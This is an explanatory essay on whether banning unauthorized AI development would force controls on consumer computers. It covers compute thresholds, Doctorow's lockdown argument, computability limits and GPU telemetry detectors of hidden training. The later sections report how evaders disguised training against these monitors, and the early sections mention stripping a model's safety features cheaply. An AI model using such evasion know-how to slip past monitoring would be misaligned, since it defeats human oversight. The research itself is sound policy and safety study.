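# Restricting general-purpose computing to prevent unauthorized AI development

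## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A ban on unauthorized artificial intelligence (AI) development forbids anyone to train, modify or run capable AI without permission from an authority, which may be a government, an alliance of governments, or a company powerful enough to set terms for its rivals. Proposals for such a ban usually begin with data centres, the buildings where AI companies keep thousands of specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the reasons for this, which are that inspectors can find these buildings and count what is in them. But ordinary computers can run the same programs more slowly, and developers need less computing power each year to build a system of a given ability. Can the authority enforce the ban by controlling only data centres, or must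 it also control the phones, laptops and gaming machines that people own?

Supporters of a ban have also raised this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues write that if methods keep improving at the historical rate, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose restricting research into better AI methods, so that consumer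 computers never become dangerous in this way. Critics fear that the controls will spread to everyone's machines anyway, an argument that goes back to the writer Cory Doctorow's "war on general-purpose computing". Aarne and Petrie, however, who studied how governments could build rules into AI chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), think consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt.

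### Computers, models and weights

A general-purpose computer, such as a laptop or a data-centre server, can run any program its owner loads, within its limits of speed and memory. Its processor carries out a small set of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or copying a value. A program is a list of these instructions, so the same machine can do a different job by running a different program.

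Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training produces the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed.

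Developers can also train a finished model a little further, which costs far less than building it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor. They could do this because Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights and run it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

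Inference needs much less hardware than training. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months before. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small open models often tune them to do well on benchmarks. Training those models took far more than one card. An authority therefore has a strong reason to act before training starts. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model capable of great harm exists, the authority must also govern inference, which requires more invasive measures.

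### Counting compute

Compute means computing power, counted either as chips or as the operations they perform. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many FLOP it can perform per second.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip for data centres, can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that the draft treaty uses. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. One H100 at full speed would take about 640 years to do that much computation. Twenty thousand H100s would take 39 days at 30 per cent of full speed, the share that Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. Because chips differ, regulators need a common measure of hardware. One H100-equivalent is any amount of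 hardware with the AI computing power of one H100.

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP or hardware above which a rule applies. Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a system can do only after training it (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Governments therefore use compute as a proxy. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the European Union nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

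The table compares the main training thresholds with a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as the most anyone could keep outside monitored facilities.

| Training threshold | Source of the rule | What applies above it | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | About a week |
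| 10²⁴ FLOP | Same draft | Prohibition | About 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reporting | About 20 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US executive order of 2023, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025 | Notice to the government and disclosure of safety tests | About 200 years |

In the draft treaty, the limit on hardware makes the limit on training enforceable. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s would have to run them without pause for two years to break the 10²⁴ limit. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute, weakens this protection. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips could reach the capability of today's two-year run in nine days. Epoch AI estimates a faster fall, to about a sixth each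 year.

### AI chips, gaming cards and laptop processors

A laptop's main processor runs a few streams of instructions very quickly, which suits web browsing or spreadsheets. A graphics processor, or GPU, performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, and around 2010 to 2012 AI researchers began training neural networks on them, because training also repeats the same arithmetic many times. AI chips such as the H100 are built for this work in data centres. They have large, fast memory (80 gigabytes on an H100) and fast connections to one another, so thousands of them can share one training run.

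Consumer hardware here means phones, laptops, consoles and gaming cards sold to the public. Gaming cards differ from AI chips mainly in degree. Aarne and Petrie write that Nvidia's leading gaming cards are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data-centre products, and arguably offer better value. Scher and colleagues also see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft doesn't depend on one, because it limits the total capacity of a cluster, whatever chips are in it.

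### Why regulators chose compute

The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of them to govern, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields and need permits and power contracts. It is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one person's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of them. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia held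 over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Algorithms and weights offer regulators none of these advantages. Once someone has published a method or a file of weights, others can copy it easily, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Keeping weights private is only a partial defence, because hackers or employees can steal them.

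It also seemed that compute could be controlled with a narrow rule. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulating only those chips would leave nearly all of the world's computers unaffected, and Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to exclude consumer hardware as far as possible.

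They do not claim this separation will last. Algorithmic progress and cheaper chips make small machines more capable. Distributed training, in which developers train one model on machines in many places over ordinary networks, would make large data centres less necessary. Some specialized models already need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adds an economic reason for doubt. If each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain, developers with modest budgets catch up, and limits on total compute may not stop the strongest capabilities from spreading.

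### Two kinds of authority

Scher and colleagues envision a coalition of states that halt AI because they believe it could kill everyone. But a ruler could impose the same ban to keep opponents weak, and a dominant company could lobby for one to keep competitors out. Sastry and colleagues warn that control of compute can "entrench authoritarian regimes" and that corporations may try to use the state's power for their own ends. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

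The authority faces the same technical problem whatever its motive. It must find the hardware, tell forbidden work from permitted work, and cope with files that anyone can copy. Its motive does affect how much leakage, or AI development that continues despite the ban, it can accept before the ban has failed.

The safety coalition fails completely if anyone builds even one superintelligence. It can permit AI development below that danger level, and the draft treaty leaves training runs under 10²² FLOP unrestricted. But the coalition must keep capability below a fixed ceiling, so as the compute needed to reach that ceiling falls, it has to monitor ever smaller amounts of hardware.

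An authority that only wants to stay ahead has an easier task. Writing about international security in general, Aarne and Petrie argue that actors with more compute will keep their lead as methods improve and can use it to defend themselves against weaker systems. On this view, the authority needs to govern only the most advanced models of the day and can let home computers become more capable. This reasoning fits a company protecting its market or a state holding back a foreign rival. The United States, for example, restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022 but made exceptions for consumer chips. But a ruler who fears what citizens could write, translate or organize with a modest model would have to suppress systems that the safety coalition would ignore.

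A coalition of governments that answer to voters would also weigh the drawbacks differently from a ruler. The coalition has to consider lost privacy and lost business, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10 per cent of US output. A stunted computer industry would harm a ruler's economy too, but the ruler may regard surveillance of the population as a benefit.

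### Three degrees of restriction

**Rules for large clusters** apply to anyone who gathers more than a set amount of computing power, and do not restrict individual chips. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, only developers who accept oversight may accumulate the chips for the largest training runs. The threshold largely determines who is covered. The US order of 2023 required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which affects a few very large companies. The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty would cover many universities and small firms.

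**Rules for every powerful chip** apply to each chip wherever it goes. The authority may register each one, license its owner, or require a built-in mechanism that limits its use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes a version in which the hardware is configured so that only authorized actors can operate the largest clusters. Aarne and Petrie consider fitting all new data-centre AI chips with a second processor that checks or enforces compliance. Under these rules, the authority must decide whether the best gaming cards count as powerful chips.

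**Rules for every device** cover phones, laptops and consoles. The authority could forbid sideloading, the installation of software from outside the maker's official store, and require locked devices, which run only software that the maker or the state has approved. It could demand remote attestation, a cryptographic report that proves to a remote party what software a device has started. Or it could order client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device searches its contents for forbidden material. Scher and colleagues reject the monitoring of consumer computers, and Sastry and colleagues want governance to exclude consumer-scale computing. Aarne and Petrie also advise against restrictions on consumer GPUs, though in a footnote they raise the idea of a small tax on generality, which would encourage makers to sell most consumer AI chips in a limited form, like the chips in today's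 games consoles.

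## Doctorow's "war on general-purpose computing" and its later versions for AI

Doctorow (2011) argued in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin, that rules against particular programs end in control of every computer. His main example was copyright. Doctorow (2012) reworked the talk as an essay, *Lockdown*. Opponents of strict limits on AI have since made much the same case, and some of them also speak of a war on computation.

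### Lessons from copyright

Lawmakers, according to Doctorow, rely on a rule of thumb. They know that a car without a hands-free phone is still a car, so they can ban the phone and leave the car's usefulness intact. They also know that nobody can make a wheel that serves ordinary drivers but is useless to bank robbers, so they don't fight robbery by regulating wheels. A computer looks like the car. Spreadsheets and games seem to be features, and a computer that can't run one of them sounds like a modest request. Doctorow argues that the computer is really like the wheel, because nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except a program somebody dislikes. (The mathematics behind this goes back to the 1930s.)

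Manufacturers can sell a computer as an "appliance", such as a games console. Its processor could still run any program, but the maker adds software that keeps the owner from installing programs or stopping the ones already running. Doctorow calls this "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

Doctorow's history of copyright shows how one rule led to another. Publishers encrypted films and music and supplied a player program that unlocked them on certain conditions. The player had to contain the key, so users could find it. Publishers then needed to stop users from sharing the unlocked files, explaining how to extract keys, and posting the keys. After the World Intellectual Property Organization's copyright treaty of 1996, countries passed laws against much of this, but copying still became easier every year. Companies also went further than the laws. Sony put hidden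 software on 6 million audio CDs. The software blocked programs that tried to read the music files and made the operating system conceal what the software was doing. Nintendo's 3DS console checked its own software for alterations and disabled itself if it found any.

Doctorow expected other industries and regulators to follow the record companies, with better reasons. Radio regulators, for example, had assumed that the manufacturer fixes what a radio can do. But loading a different program can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air-traffic transmitter, and the US telecoms regulator had already asked whether such radios should have to run on locked machines. He also named 3D printing, self-driving cars and biotechnology, but not AI. He admitted that some future programs would frighten even him, but he thought that banning them would fail and leave the surveillance in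 place.

The copyright record supports only part of this. Companies added hidden controls to their own products, and weak rules led to demands for stronger ones, but the record includes no case of a state locking every PC. The US Stop Online Piracy Act, which Doctorow expected to "break" the internet, was close to passing when he spoke, but Congress shelved it within weeks. Illegal copying continued, and governments tolerated it.

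The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had described a different route to locked machines in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He contrasted the open PC, which runs code from anyone, with the "tethered appliance", which the vendor still controls after the sale. Zittrain feared that users would choose appliances themselves because viruses and other malware made open PCs risky. If he is right, a government that wants a lockdown may be able to pressure the companies that already decide which programs run, instead of building one itself. Doctorow reports that human rights activists had a similar worry about UEFI, the software that starts a modern PC and can refuse any operating system without an approved digital signature. They feared that repressive governments would withhold signatures from systems that lacked surveillance tools.

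### The argument applied to AI

Any computer can play a copied song, so Doctorow needed no assumption about computing power. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and while that remains true a ban can leave home computers alone. The AI version of the argument therefore needs a further premise, that the requirement keeps falling. In full, it runs:

1. Universality: nobody can build a general-purpose computer that refuses only AI programs.
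2. Falling compute: developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so consumer hardware will eventually be enough.
3. Enforcement follows capability: a ban on that capability must cover every machine that can reach it.
4. No cheaper substitute: nothing less than control of those machines will stop people from using them for forbidden AI.
5. Therefore, an authority that keeps the ban for long enough must either lock down consumer computers or let the ban fail.

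The programmer Jeremy Howard relies mainly on **universality**. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. He extends the premise from computers to models, arguing that a trained model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee that a person with full access to it will do no harm. To prevent harm, he argues, the developer can only keep the weights private and offer the public a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Willison (2024) quotes a later version of the argument, in which the maker of a model has no more control over its uses than the maker of a web browser or calculator.

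*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a later essay by thedavidsj, uses universality to argue against controls on data-centre chips. Supporters of such controls often compare the chips to uranium. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) likens large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and thinks chips are easier to control because makers can build security mechanisms into them. According to thedavidsj, the comparison fails because uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can guard the uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government that wants to prevent dangerous uses has to look into everyone's uses. After spending months looking for a mechanism that would block only the dangerous uses and leave other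 users their privacy, thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, concluded that there probably wasn't one.

This argument applies today, whether or not home computers ever become capable enough. It is strongest against rules that separate permitted from forbidden work. A limit on how many chips anyone may hold doesn't require that distinction, and thedavidsj accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need both limits on chips and rules about which work is permitted.

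*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article from May 2024, classifies controls built into AI chips as technological protection measures, the term in copyright law for the digital locks in Doctorow's history. It warns that controls introduced for national security might end up mainly protecting companies' intellectual property.

Falling compute requirements matter most to Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, researchers who argued against an AI pause in a 2023 debate. Barnett starts from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. He reasons that if training methods became as efficient as human learning, about 10²⁴ FLOP would eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much compute cost around $1 million when he wrote, and the draft treaty's prohibition begins at the same level. He adds that even if a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 per cent, about a decade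 of normal progress in chips could bring them back down. His figure is a guess about future methods, but his argument holds as long as some such figure exists and consumer hardware reaches it.

Belrose points out that most proposals for a pause leave chip research alone because graphics cards have many other uses. The cards' performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, and enforcement would become harder each year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint for AI development. That article concerns rivalry between states, which can buy or make chips in bulk, so it gives little support to a claim about laptops.

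**Enforcement follows capability.** Here Howard turns from models to personal computers. He expects people to get around limits on data centres by pooling gaming graphics cards over the internet, as volunteers once lent their home computers to the science projects Folding@home and SETI@home. Those projects show that volunteers will join, but they are much weaker evidence that home computers could train a leading model together, because training requires the machines to exchange far more data.

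Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yo Shavit, who designed a system for monitoring AI chips. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing citizens' personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and would therefore exempt them. Howard replies that a ban with this exemption will not work, and that only "global surveillance of all computers", together with the bombing of data centres, could guarantee the compliance sought in the white paper.

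A company protecting its market could tolerate some people evading its restrictions, but a safety coalition could not once people were able to develop dangerous AI on home computers.

Barnett extends the premise from hardware to research. Better methods come largely from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would require "a police force that prevents the proliferation of what is ordinarily considered free speech". The draft treaty would restrict research anyway, to avoid monitoring consumer computers. If both arguments are right, a lasting ban must restrict either what people may run on their computers or what they may study and publish.

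The premise that **no milder policy would work** has the least evidence behind it. Barnett defends it by comparison with tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would gain from a common minimum tax, yet some countries still undercut the rest because they profit from it. AI could be far more profitable, so he thinks only a world government could hold every country to a ban. Readers of his essay suggested that a strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, might prevent much of the unauthorized development when combined with controls on the supply chain for advanced hardware. Barnett answered that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas someone who trains a capable AI once can copy it at little cost. That is a good reason to doubt that a taboo alone would be enough, but it doesn't show that a taboo combined with supply controls would fail.

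Instead of a ban, Howard would regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA. He concedes that this would be a big job but considers it much smaller than restricting all the world's computers. The white paper replies that developers often cannot predict a model's abilities, so rules that apply only once it is in use may come too late. Howard's approach would suit an authority worried about people misusing AI, but it would do little for one that fears the system itself, or for a ruler who objects to citizens having capable AI at all.

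### Short bans and abandoned bans

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, went straight to the conclusion in September 2023, when he worried on the blog Technology Liberation Front that AI policy could become "an all-out war on computation". He called authoritarian control of computing and science a very real existential risk, and powerful AI a hypothetical one. Yet the measures then under discussion in Washington were mainly licences for developers of advanced models. They would lead to control of all computing only if every premise in the list held and the policy lasted.

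The length of a ban makes an enormous difference to whether home computers matter. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as the draft treaty assumes, it would fall 9-fold during a two-year ban and about 59,000-fold during a ten-year ban. At Epoch AI's faster rate, it would fall 36-fold and about 60 million-fold. Nobody knows whether either trend would continue for a decade, and a ban that restricted research would slow it. But a short ban could easily end before home computers mattered. Barnett says that a police state might be needed to sustain a pause for "more than a few decades", but he admits that even this is uncertain and takes no firm position on brief pauses.

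Barnett doubts that a pause would stay brief. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. He also expects that nobody will soon be able to prove an advanced AI system safe, so a government would have no clear point at which to lift the ban. But he notes that scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of open-ended restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

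Even a long ban need not produce a lockdown, because the argument's conclusion is "lockdown or failure", and the ban could fail. One critic replied to Barnett that people and states "will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism". On this view, governments would drop the ban before they accepted total control, and the ban would still have delayed AI development. Barnett answered that his objection counts either way, as a reason to think a long ban unworkable or as a description of the harm it would do. He also pointed out that about 26 per cent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. Belrose doubts that a global pause could work, and thinks that if it did, the world government behind it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

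The critic's reply is convincing for governments that voters can remove, but much less so for a ruler who already watches the population and would lose little by watching its computers too. An authority could also choose partial limits, such as controlling the best gaming cards and tolerating whatever people manage on older machines. A safety coalition could do this only until people could use those machines to build the AI it fears.

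The debate also concerns what would happen without a ban. thedavidsj thinks strict control of compute is probably more dangerous than the AI risks it would reduce, especially while democracies are weakening. Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he does not think the evidence shows that it is. The dispute resumed in July 2026 over Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to track AI chips together. Critics called it a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander (2026) rejects that charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. A defender of the plan, in a discussion of the critique *ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, argued that surveillance could become even worse under the alternatives.

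## Why a computer cannot be built to run everything except AI

Two mathematical results support universality, the first premise of the lockdown argument. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one machine can do the work of any other, and Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no method can always determine from a program what it will compute. An authority could still restrict AI in several ways despite these results.

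### One machine that can imitate any other

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing wanted to define exactly what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. He imagined a machine with a paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. Based on that symbol and the machine's current internal state, a table of rules determines whether the machine writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and changes its state.

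Turing then wrote the table of rules as a string of letters, so that it could go on a tape like any other data. He designed a machine that reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out, producing the same output as the original. This universal machine's own rules never change, so the user gives it a new job by putting a different machine's rules on the tape. A modern computer follows the same principle, with a fixed processor and a program in memory.

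A universal machine needs very few built-in operations. A processor that can add, compare and copy numbers can also multiply them by adding repeatedly, and training a neural network requires little beyond these four operations. A manufacturer could leave multiplication out of a processor, but this would only slow AI down, along with most other software.

### Why no inspector can judge every program

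A computer might still inspect each program before running it and refuse the ones that do AI. To do this, it would need a way to tell from a program's text what the program will do.

Turing found the first limit on such methods. He proved that no machine can decide, for every machine whose description it receives, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. The better-known version is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker always answers this correctly. Someone could then write a new program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When the new program is given its own text, it runs forever if the checker answers "stops" and stops if the checker answers "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot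 exist.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Take any property that depends only on a program's results, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof works by showing that such a method would also solve the halting problem. For AI, the property could be "given a set of examples, this program outputs the weights of a neural network trained on them". The proof then runs:

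1. Suppose a detector can read any program and always decide correctly whether it has this property.
2. Take any program A and any input for it. Write a new program, T, that first runs A on that input, discards the result, and then trains a neural network on whatever examples the user supplies.
3. If A stops, T goes on to train the network and output its weights. If A runs forever, T never reaches the training and outputs nothing.
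4. The detector's answer about T therefore reveals whether A stops. Since no method can do that for every A, the detector cannot exist.

Allowing only programs that always finish would not help, because Rice found that his result still holds for a large class of such programs. A more serious objection is that the proofs assume unlimited memory, while a real computer has a finite number of possible states. In theory, a checker could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so nobody could carry out this check in general.

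### What the theorem does not forbid

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect blacklist, which would block every AI program and allow every other program. An authority that accepts an imperfect restriction still has options.

The authority can use a whitelist of approved programs. The computer checks each program's digital fingerprint against the list, without having to determine what the program does. Phones and consoles that accept only signed software already work in much this way. The authority could also approve only programs written in a restricted form that makes them easy to check, though this would reject many harmless programs. Rice noted that there will be "special methods for particular functions".

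Limiting scale doesn't require understanding the program either. A chip can count its operations and stop at a set number. A manufacturer can fit less memory, or slow the connections between chips so that thousands of them cannot share a training run. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is one such limit. These limits restrict a large weather simulation as much as a large AI model.

Finally, an authority can use detectors that are sometimes wrong. Programmers routinely use tools that find many of the errors in a program, even though the theorem also rules out a tool that finds every error.

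### An approved spreadsheet can train a neural network

A whitelist has a large gap, because many ordinary programs run instructions that their users write. A spreadsheet is enough to show this. Suppose a user wants to train a model with a single weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. The training example has an input of 3 and a correct output of 6, and the weight starts at 1. The prediction is therefore 3, and the error, prediction minus correct output, is −3. Each row of the sheet calculates a new weight with this formula:

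new weight = old weight − 0.05 × error × input

The first update raises the weight to 1.45 and the second to about 1.70. After ten updates it is about 1.997, close to the correct value of 2. A neural network has many more weights, arranged in layers, and applies a simple function between the layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Spreadsheets have functions for this too, so the formulas become longer but the user doesn't have to install another program.

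A whitelist that includes a web browser also lets in the scripts the browser runs, because each script is only a file that the browser reads. These scripts can come from any page the user opens, and the browser can let them use the graphics card. To close this gap, the authority would have to restrict every program that interprets code, including browsers, spreadsheets, databases and many games, as well as the tools that programmers use to write new software. If computers accepted only approved scripts, programming would become a licensed activity, and even a student would need permission to run a first exercise. No automatic test would work for every program, so the officials who approved them would have to read code, run trials or trust the people they had licensed.

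The authority could avoid much of this by combining the whitelist with a limit on scale. Approved programs would run at full speed, while anyone could still write and run other programs, but the computer would run those slowly, with little memory and no access to the graphics card.

How slow unapproved programs would have to be depends on the aim of the ban. A home-made program that performed a trillion operations per second would take more than 300 years to reach 10²² FLOP, the draft treaty's lowest threshold, so for now a safety coalition could ignore it. A ruler who wanted to stop citizens from using modest language models would need a much lower speed limit. Running such a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each word, or about 16 billion operations per word for a model with 8 billion weights. At a trillion operations per second, the model could produce about 60 words a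 second if arithmetic were the only constraint. To hold it to one word a minute, the ruler would have to cut the speed of unapproved programs nearly 4,000-fold.

### Why AI is hard to recognize by its arithmetic

Because reading a program does not always show what it will do, an authority might watch the chip while the program runs. But AI uses the same arithmetic as much other software. Its main operation is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers by multiplying their entries and adding up the results. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90 per cent of the arithmetic in large language models. Games also use it to rotate objects and move the camera, so a chip that blocked it would be nearly useless for graphics. Engineers use it to simulate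 physical systems, and signal processing depends on it as well.

Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations.

Training does have a recognizable pattern of computation and power use. Inference only runs data forward through the network, while training also works backward to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. Training then updates the weights, which mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Several research groups have built detectors that look for such differences.

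### How well current detectors work

According to Ansari, earlier detectors identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres where nobody was trying to hide it. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested these detectors against deliberate evasion. Researchers published such tests later that year.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector that identifies AI training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, three of them consumer models. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The detector, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, distinguished training from everything else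 with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector. In the last round, the evaders knew how the detector worked, and their disguises succeeded up to 94 per cent of the time. After the researchers retrained the detector on similar disguises, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of training disguised in ways it had not encountered. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the detector caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. Detection is therefore easier for an authority policing large clusters than for one policing single machines.

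These figures also depend on genuine readings. A computer's owner controls the software that reports them and could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari say the chip must protect the readings from tampering. Using their detector on home computers would therefore require a part in each computer that its owner could not control.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, so that they did not have to rely on the owner's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for unfamiliar models. They also tested it on four unfamiliar ways of disguising training, and it detected at least 99 per cent of training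 under three of them. The fourth hid small updates among long stretches of inference, and the detector identified only 48 to 88 per cent of that training. Adding a check for the dip in power during an update raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every machine.

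A third detector works like a whitelist. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 doing only the work its operator had declared (inference and idling). The detector flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training, and found all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of declared inference. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts a disguise to defeat it.

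The weak point is the original recording. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the detector signaled an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice, but an operator could do more damage by secretly training a model while the inspector makes the recording, because the detector may then treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Home computers have a more basic problem. Their owners use them for many things and regularly install new programs, so no inspector could record everything a home computer might legitimately do.

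Even detectors that are only occasionally wrong produce many false alarms when they monitor many machines. If an authority checked a million home computers once and ten were secretly training AI, a detector with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised work would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30,000 innocent owners. Data centres would have the same problem. Kimpson saw one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. A single alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could demand more evidence before acting, but brief training runs would then be more likely to escape detection.

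Monfared and colleagues considered the hardest case, in which an inspector can trust neither the computer nor its GPU. The inspector sends the GPU puzzles at intervals and times the answers. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answers arrive late. In one test, answers slowed when a small language model was running on the same GPU, and slowed further with a larger one. Such tests can reveal that a chip is busy, which could be useful if the operator has promised to leave it idle, but they are much less useful on a gaming computer, which may be busy for many reasons.

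### Nvidia's attempt to slow one kind of computation

In 2021, Nvidia tried to sell general-purpose chips that were bad at one job, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying its gaming cards to repeat one kind of calculation as fast as possible for a chance to earn new coins. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) announced that Nvidia would make its new RTX 3060 card less attractive to miners, and introduced a separate line of products for mining. Nvidia acknowledged in the announcement that GPUs "are programmable" and that users keep finding new applications for them, including deep learning.

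The RTX 3060's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, checked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate* (2021). The restriction did not depend on the driver alone, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* (2021). Even so, Nvidia accidentally disabled it in some configurations within weeks. A driver for developers included internal code that switched the limit off, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* (2021). Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver.

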